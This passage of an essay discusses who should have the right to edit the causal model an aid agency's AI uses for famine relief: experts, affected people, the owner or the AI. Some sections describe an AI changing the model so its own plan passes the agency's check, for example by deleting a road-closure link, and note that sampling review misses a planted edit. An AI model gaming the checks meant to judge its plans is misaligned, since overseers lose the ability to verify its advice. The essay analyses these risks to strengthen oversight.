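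Even then, an AI that helps to write the graph could choose the arrows and base strengths to support an answer it already had. The calculation would be correct, but the graph would be a rationalisation. This matters less than it may seem, because overseers need the graph to justify the conclusion, not to record the AI's thoughts. Barnes and Christiano observe that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from how they reached their belief, because an expert's judgment often comes from experience that a layperson can't check. But for the graph to justify the conclusion without relying on the AI's word, overseers have to check the arrows against other evidence, and somebody has to look for the ones the AI left out.

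### Whether people can review edits fast enough

AI can propose edits much faster than people can check them. Suppose the agency's AI reads new reports and suggests 1,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. If a better AI suggests 10,000 a day, the agency will need about 210 reviewers or a different way to check them.

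Reviewers who can't keep up may simply approve what they see. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. To intervene well, reviewers need to understand when action is necessary, be able to take it, and have enough time from their organisation. They can also introduce mistakes of their own.

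Better tools may not save as much time as their designers hope. Jain and Khurana report that experts who feel they must check an AI's suggestions step by step can lose all the time the AI saved them. Vasileiou and colleagues regard it as an open question whether inspecting and correcting an argument graph takes longer than making the decision without one. A graph can also mislead a hurried reader. In one of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, two labels are nearly tied at 0.045 and 0.044, but the software rescales the scores to 1.00 and 0.99 for display, which suggests high confidence in both.

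Sorting edits by how much review they need saves work, though nobody has measured how much. Akhtar and Freeman describe an invented site with 247 sensors and other data points to label, of which 18 are ambiguous. The ambiguous ones would get a full set of arguments and the other 229 a shorter review. A person would still look at every label before it took effect. The agency could likewise sort edits to its causal model by how much they change the AI's recommendations.

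A limit on how much edits can change an estimate without review has to apply to the total change since people last reviewed that part of the model, not just to each edit, because small changes add up. By the earlier figures, a peace deal cuts the risk of poor yields by 0.20. If the agency reviews only edits that change an estimate by more than 0.02, twenty unreviewed edits of 0.01 each can cancel that benefit.

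Reviewers could check a random sample of the remaining edits, which works well for catching a careless AI but poorly for catching a deliberate attack. If 20 of 1,000 edits are bad and reviewers examine 50, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and over several days they will almost certainly notice that something is wrong. But if somebody has planted a single harmful edit, the same sample has only a 5% chance of including it.

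The agency could also limit the AI to as many edits a day as its staff can check, and have it submit the most important ones first. The model would then lag behind the latest reports, which might be dangerous during a fast-moving famine. For urgent facts, such as a closed road, the agency could let an edit take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a person confirms it. A new causal arrow is rarely that urgent, and can wait until someone has time to read the case for it.

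## Who should have the right to change which part

Someone has to weigh the argument for a new causal arrow and decide whether to add it to the model. The agency could give this decision to experts in the subject, the people affected by its AI's advice, the model's owner, or the AI. Choosing between experts and the public resembles the choice between *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, and democracy, which political philosophers have long debated.

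### Experts

The usual argument for epistocracy is that political questions have right answers, some people know those answers better than others, and those people should therefore rule. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out this argument to criticise a well-known reply to it.

It is hard to deny that a causal model can be right or wrong, and that some people know more than others about what belongs in it. Whether conflict lowers crop yields is a factual question, and an agronomist with twenty years in the region is more likely to know the answer than a visitor. It is harder to show that knowing more gives someone the right to decide. Brennan argues that it does in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, by comparing voters with jurors. A jury that ignores the evidence, or convicts a man for being a Muslim, wrongs him even if he is guilty. Brennan concludes that when a decision has high stakes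 and people are forced to live with it, competent people must make it competently. An aid agency doesn't force anyone to accept its advice, but a family that depends on the agency's food can't go elsewhere when the AI sends the convoy to the wrong district.

Brennan's principle also restricts experts, because it applies to each decision as well as to the people who make it. An expert who approves arrows in the model without reading the evidence violates it, even if every arrow is correct.

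In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that expertise entitles someone to power over others. A doctor may know best how to treat a patient, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* he adds what he calls the demographic objection. He accepts that education improves people's judgment, other things being equal, but educated people may share some bias that cancels the benefit. Choosing a sample of them balanced by race, class and gender wouldn't rule this out, since they may have biases that nobody can measure or has thought of. Estlund doesn't claim to have found such a bias. He argues that it is reasonable to suspect one, and that power over people should rest on grounds that no reasonable person among them could reject.

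Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail this test, but considers it a worse injustice to give incompetent people power over others. Moraro (2018) replies in *Against Epistocracy* that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. A pesticide company's entomologist may understand locusts better than anyone at the agency, but that doesn't justify giving the company the final say on how the model represents their effect on harvests.

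Experts have a better claim to edit a causal model than to rule a country, because the agency can limit their power and take it back. It could let a climatologist decide only which arrows connect rainfall to other variables, and replace her if forecasts based on those arrows keep failing. Suspicions of hidden bias are also less of a concern when an experiment or a few more seasons could reveal it, but the agency most needs expert opinion on arrows that nobody can test, where that concern is greatest.

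### The people affected

One argument for including everyone is that it will improve the decision. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, argues that a group's success depends on its members' ability and on their *cognitive diversity*, the variety of ways they see and approach a problem. Including more people tends to increase that variety, so larger groups should decide better if nothing else changes.

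She relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individuals. For a small example, adapted from Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, suppose there are four possible drafts of the famine model, and an agronomist and a herder can each improve some of them.

| Current draft | Quality | After the agronomist's changes | After the herder's changes |
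|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A |
| B | 0.50 | B | C |
| C | 0.75 | D | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D |

If every starting draft is equally likely, the agronomist alone reaches an average quality of 0.75 and the herder alone about 0.69. But a hundred identical agronomists who start from A all get stuck at B, while an agronomist and a herder who take turns always reach D.

The theorem assumes that everyone ranks the drafts in the same order, that nobody ever makes a draft worse, and that someone can improve any draft except the best. Romaniega argues that such assumptions lead almost directly to the theorem's conclusion, and that ability beats diversity under assumptions he finds more realistic. People working on a shared world model do sometimes make a draft worse, and the agronomist and the herder may disagree about which draft is better.

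The theorem also can't justify a public vote on a single arrow. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that its assumptions contradict one another when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that somebody can move the group from the wrong option to the right one, and that nobody would always get the right answer alone. With two options, anyone who can make that move would always get the right answer alone. So the theorem gives some support to letting a wide public propose and criticise drafts, but none to letting them all vote yes or no at the end. Estlund points out that an elite could listen to everybody and then vote in private. Landemore defends voting with a separate argument, that people who look at different aspects of a question tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel. She accepts that majority rule will amplify any prejudice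 the voters share.

Regardless of any theorem, people in the region also have a claim because they know things about their own lives that experts would have to ask them about, and because they suffer if the model is wrong. For instance, an economist may draw an arrow from food deliveries to hunger without knowing that women in one district can't safely walk to the place where the trucks stop. María Pía Méndez has argued that a well-informed but homogeneous elite would lack reliable information about how other people want policies carried out. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, disputes that this counts against epistocracy.

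In practice, few people might take part. The public consultation on the EU's AI Act received a little over 400 responses from a union of about 450 million people, according to *AI Literacy* (2026). Some of those responses came from universities and campaign groups. People who respond will often be unusually educated, organised or angry. *Are there demographic objections to democracy* asks whether Estlund's objection to educated elites also counts against democracy. The objection seems to apply to a consultation that few people answer.

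When a group has to be small, Landemore (2013) recommends choosing its members at random. The agency would need to pay them and explain the model to them. A small random panel can also miss a minority entirely. If herders are a tenth of the population, a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including none, and a panel of 50 has about a 0.5% chance. If the panel has only 12 places, the agency should reserve some for groups that the model is likely to affect in unusual ways.

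Estlund also argues that someone who says rural voters or victims of injustice have special insight is claiming to know better than others, and that the insight may come with its own distortions. So the agency has good reason to listen to someone who has suffered a famine, but having suffered it doesn't show that they are right about what caused it.

### The owner

The practical arguments for letting a model's owner change it have some merit. The owner can correct a dangerous mistake in minutes, while a committee may need weeks. The owner may also have to pay if bad advice hurts someone, and it seems unfair to hold a company responsible for arrows it had no power to remove.

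Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *How should AI knowledge be governed?* what is wrong with leaving everything to a company. They write about AI in education, which increasingly tells students whether they have understood something and what to learn next. A company may consult teachers, but it makes the final decision itself, usually out of public view. Its procedures exist to manage products and risks, and give outsiders no way to contest what the company treats as knowledge.

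Liability can also give an owner a reason to make the model less accurate. A company that sells both seed and the model would prefer to leave out a causal link from its seed to exhausted soil. Liability justifies a power to stop harm, but not the much broader power to decide what the model contains. The owner could be allowed to suspend a link immediately if it publishes its reason, with the suspension ending after two weeks unless reviewers confirm it. During the suspension, the AI should withhold advice that depends on the link.

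Another possibility is to change how the owner is governed. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways to govern technology, suggests that a company might replace one of its board members with a collective decision process. That would give the public some influence over the company, though the other board members could easily outvote it.

### The AI

An AI can read more reports than any committee, and it doesn't get tired. There is some evidence that AI reviewers improve a shared model. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026) built a system in which some AI agents extract facts from documents and others, each responsible for a subject, decide which facts enter a knowledge graph. The reviewing agents can approve, reject, revise or escalate a fact, and the system records who decided and why. The researchers tested four ways of admitting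 facts on 100 scientific documents and used the F1 score to compare the results with a reference graph.

| How facts enter the graph | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Directly | 0.106 |
| After a check that the source supports them | 0.107 |
| After that check and a decision by one AI reviewer | 0.143 |
| After a decision by AI reviewers for each subject | 0.156 |

Most of the improvement came from having any reviewer at all. Dividing the work by subject added a little more, but that gain may have come from the subject reviewers' ability to revise facts and consult the existing graph, since the single reviewer could only accept or reject. The scores are low partly because a fact counted only if it matched the reference graph exactly. Every reviewer ran on the same model, GPT-5, so calling one an expert in methods and another an expert in tasks wouldn't remove the mistakes they share. The test measured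 whether the graph matched the documents, which is easier to judge than whether conflict lowers yields.

The main objection to letting the AI change the causal model will remain even as AIs get better at all of this. If the agency checks the AI's plans against the model, an AI that can change the model can change the result of the check. Suppose it plans to send all the grain along one road, and the model predicts hunger because fighting often closes that road. The AI could look for a safer route, or it could delete the link from fighting to road closures, and the plan would then pass. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because an AI trained to produce plans that pass will tend to find whichever way is easier.

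A separate AI reviewer would help if it came from another developer and gained nothing when plans passed. It could reject edits that break human-written rules, such as the ban on loops, and could argue against any edit. But people should make the final decision on the links the agency uses to judge the AI's own plans.

### Values in the choice of structure

Even a reviewer who never made a factual mistake would face choices that facts don't settle, such as which outcomes to include in the model. The AI can only weigh outcomes that have a variable. If the famine model includes deaths and hunger but not the sale of land, a plan under which families survive by selling their fields will look as good as one under which they keep them. Making the arrows between the existing variables more accurate won't correct that.

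A definition can leave people out in the same way. Suppose the model counts a household as poor if it has less than $2 a day for each member. A couple with three children and $12 a day has $2.40 each, so the model doesn't count them as poor. But if the parents consume $3.60 each, the children get only $1.60 each. If the model measured poverty person by person, it would count the children as poor, and aid based on the model would go to their household.

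A variable for race raises another difficulty because it can stand for how people describe themselves, how others see them, or where their ancestors came from. An employer who discriminates responds to how an applicant looks, while the risk of sickle-cell disease depends on ancestry, so an arrow that is right under one definition can be wrong under another. In *A Liberal Impossibility of Abstract Argumentation*, Nan Li describes an imagined World Bank committee debating whether polluting industries should move to poor countries. In one argument, the cost of illness and death is measured by lost earnings, and under that definition pollution does the least harm where wages are lowest.

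How much evidence a link needs is also partly a question of values. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas revived an older argument about this, known as *inductive risk*. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed cancer. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, and calling it healthy risks people's lives, so a scientist who has to choose must consider which mistake would be worse.

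For a link in a causal model, this reasoning gives a formula. If including a false link would do harm *H₁* and leaving out a true one would do harm *H₂*, the agency should include the link when its probability is above

H₁ / (H₁ + H₂)

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the model's structure, because they weigh the possible errors differently. For example, if the model includes an arrow from grazing to poor crop yields, and the agency acts on it, herders lose pasture needlessly if the link is false. If the agency leaves out the arrow and the link is real, farmers lose grain. Someone who considers the two losses equally bad will include the arrow at any probability above 50%, while someone who considers the loss of pasture three times as bad will want more than 75%. If the evidence makes the link 60% likely, the first person will include the arrow and the second will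 leave it out.

Richard Jeffrey answered the older form of this argument in the 1950s by saying that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. A shared world model can partly do this by giving the link a weight of 0.6, which the AI then uses for every decision. But nobody can give a weight to every possible link among hundreds of variables, so somebody still has to decide which possibilities are serious enough to include and when to stop investigating them.

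### Dividing the rights, and a paradox

These arguments suggest that experts should decide which arrows the evidence supports, and the people affected should decide which outcomes the model has to include and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The agency could also divide the experts' work by subject. This division of rights is a sensible starting point, but it can fail in a way that better experts wouldn't prevent.

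Suppose two of the three experts in the example from Bradley and colleagues each decide part of the model. Ben, a political scientist, decides whether famine causes conflict, and Cleo, an agronomist, decides whether poor yields cause famine. Anything they both agree on also goes into the model.

| | yields → famine | famine → conflict | conflict → yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
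| Cleo | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Yes, because Cleo decides | Yes, because Ben decides | Yes, because they agree |

The result is a loop, although neither person drew one. To remove it, the agency must either overrule an expert on her own subject or reject an arrow that everyone accepts.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) proves that this problem is general. It builds on Amartya Sen's 1970 result that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. Two questions are connected if an answer to one can rule out an answer to the other once certain other questions are settled. If one person has the right to decide one of two connected questions and someone else has the right to decide the other, no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, respect both rights, adopt every unanimous opinion and always give a consistent result.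 Giving the rights to groups instead doesn't avoid the conflict, even if a group may use its right only when all its members agree.

In a causal graph, two links are connected in this sense if they could both be part of one loop. Two arrows into famine can't be, so the agency could safely let one expert decide whether conflict causes famine directly and another decide whether poor yields do. But dividing decisions by subject would more naturally give the agronomist every arrow into yields and the political scientist every arrow into conflict. If the agronomist then accepts an arrow from conflict to yields and the political scientist accepts the reverse, those two decisions create a loop, even without a unanimity rule. Giving every variable a date prevents such loops, so each expert can decide without restricting the others' choices.

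Dates don't prevent a conflict over conclusions. In an example from Dietrich and List, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half says yes to its own question and no to the other's, so every member denies that there will be warming. But if the committee accepts its experts' answers to both questions, it must conclude that there will be warming.

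An AI that reasons from a shared model will automatically side with the experts, because it derives its conclusion from the links without asking the committee about it. Dietrich and List leave open which side should win, since that depends on how reliable people are on each question. In this example the AI's answer seems right, because each half of the committee rejects the conclusion only on the basis of its opinion about a subject the other half knows better. If the members had also looked at temperature records and found no warming, their agreement would be independent evidence that one of the two expert judgments was wrong, and the agency should reopen both.

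Dietrich and List also show that the paradox disappears if even one person defers to the others on the questions those others have the right to decide. Suppose Ben accepts Cleo's arrow from yields to famine. His own graph then contains a loop, so he has to give up one of his other arrows before the agency combines the graphs. The agency can't rely on people to defer, but it can ask each expert to redraw their graph with everyone else's decisions filled in. If Ben still wants to keep all his arrows, the agency will at least know where the disagreement is before the AI uses the model.

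Argument graphs have the same problem. Nan Li considers two people who each have the right to decide whether one particular argument attacks another, and who agree on a third attack. The three attacks can form a cycle in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. If the group accepts A, it must reject B and therefore accept C, which attacks A. The proof requires the group to accept or reject every argument, so a system that could mark arguments as undecided would avoid the contradiction, but it wouldn't reach an answer.

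People can also have a right to decide a question because it affects them, rather than because they know about it. The theorem covers these rights too, but better evidence about people's reliability can't settle conflicts involving them. If herders have the right to say what counts as a loss to them, and this clashes with something everyone else wants from the model, the agency has to decide how much weight to give that right.

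### The Open Cognitive Graph

Li and colleagues offer the most explicit plan for dividing authority over a structure that an AI reasons with. Their *Open Cognitive Graph* describes how students learn a subject, including the prerequisites for each concept, common misconceptions, useful analogies, and intermediate ideas that help with difficult steps. Each entry records who contributed it, the evidence for it, and when someone last checked it. Students interact with a language model, which has to follow the graph when choosing what to teach next.

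The graph's common layer, the *trunk*, contains what the field considers settled. An Academic Committee maintains it, and changes to it need stronger justification and collective review. Communities can build *branches* on the trunk to suit their own students and traditions, and a Community Council represents the people who maintain and use them. A non-profit foundation owns the system, and its charter forbids selling it.

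Li and colleagues illustrate the plan with a science course. Teachers notice that students who understand energy as a property of objects struggle to see it as something that a whole system conserves. The graph has a direct link from "energy as property" to "energy conservation". The change then goes through these steps:

1. A group of teachers who maintain a branch propose putting two concepts, "energy transfer" and "system boundaries", between the two.
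2. Software checks that no concept has become a prerequisite of itself.
3. Researchers compare the proposal with what is known about how children learn about energy.
4. Some classes try the new sequence, and it improves their results.
5. The branch adopts the change.
6. The Academic Committee reviews the evidence and adds the change to the trunk, from which it spreads to every branch.

This case is imagined, so no classes tried the new sequence and no committee approved it. Li and colleagues call the case "envisioned" but later write that it demonstrates that the plan can be implemented, when it shows only that the steps are consistent with each other.

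The order of the steps is still a good idea. People close to a problem can act on it in their own branch without waiting for the committee, and the committee then judges a change that has already been tried. Li and colleagues also suggest starting with a small trunk of core concepts, which would keep the early cost down. They admit that the process would be slower than a company's, but think legitimate decisions are worth the delay.

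Li and colleagues also chose an easy case. The teachers, the researchers and the committee all want the same thing, a test can show within months whether the change works, and nobody is worse off if it does. When people disagree about values, or academics disagree among themselves, Li and colleagues want the trunk to favor neither side and each side to keep its own branch. The difficult decision is then which disputes are of that kind. If the Academic Committee decides, it can treat its own values as settled knowledge. Branches offer limited protection because corrections to the trunk spread to all of them, a rule meant to stop any community from overriding a change needed for safety.

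Branches also suit schools better than they suit an aid agency. Two schools can teach energy in different orders without interfering with each other, but the agency has to make a single decision about whether to close a pasture.

### A link that experts accept and herders reject

Suppose the agency's agronomists agree that grazing lowers crop yields, because animals trample the fields and eat the young plants. The herders deny this. They say their animals manure the soil, and harvests are poor because farmers have spread onto bad land, where the herds also go. If the model includes an arrow from grazing to crop yields, the AI recommends closing the pasture.

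If agronomists have the final say on everything that affects yields, the arrow stays and the herders' explanation is never considered. Giving the herders a veto would remove the arrow, but the farmers are affected too, and some have lost crops. If every affected group had a veto, the model would contain only links that no group opposes. The owner may prefer whichever answer pleases the government that lets it work in the country. An AI that learned from published reports would probably side with the agronomists, because herders publish very little. With an Open Cognitive Graph, the committee could add the arrow to the trunk on the grounds that no academic disputes it.

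None of these divisions separates the herders' possible objections from one another. Part of their objection is a rival causal theory, which the agency can test, that poor soil both attracts herds and lowers yields. Suppose half the fields have good soil and half have poor soil, and harvests are bad on 20% of the good fields and 50% of the poor ones, whether or not animals graze there. If herds use a fifth of the good fields and four-fifths of the poor ones, harvests will be bad on 44% of the grazed fields and 26% of the others. An agronomist who looked only at those totals would see strong evidence for an arrow from grazing to bad harvests. Comparing fields with the same soil would show that grazing made no difference.

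Experts have made roughly this kind of mistake. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, British scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. The scientists expected the soil to lock up the radioactive caesium, as clay does. But plants kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had ignored much of what the farmers knew about local land and grazing. The farmers didn't know the chemistry of caesium, but they could have told the scientists how much conditions varied from one hillside to the next.

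So an affected group should be able to make the agency examine a rival structure, even if no expert supports it. While the agency investigates, the model should show the arrow as disputed, and the AI shouldn't recommend anything that would be hard to reverse if the herders turned out to be right.

The herders may also accept that the arrow is probably real but think 60% isn't enough to justify taking away their pasture. That is an objection to the threshold, and agronomists have no special authority over the threshold. Herders and farmers both stand to lose from a mistake, so a panel that includes both should decide how the agency weighs their losses, preferably before anyone knows what the soil comparison will show.

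If the comparison then supports the agronomists, the arrow should stay in the model even if every herder still rejects it. Without it, the farmers would get false advice, and the herders would not see a problem they may need to plan for. The herders can still oppose the closure, or demand other land or payment in return. The arrow means only that grazing lowers yields, so the agency can accept it and still decide to leave the pasture open.
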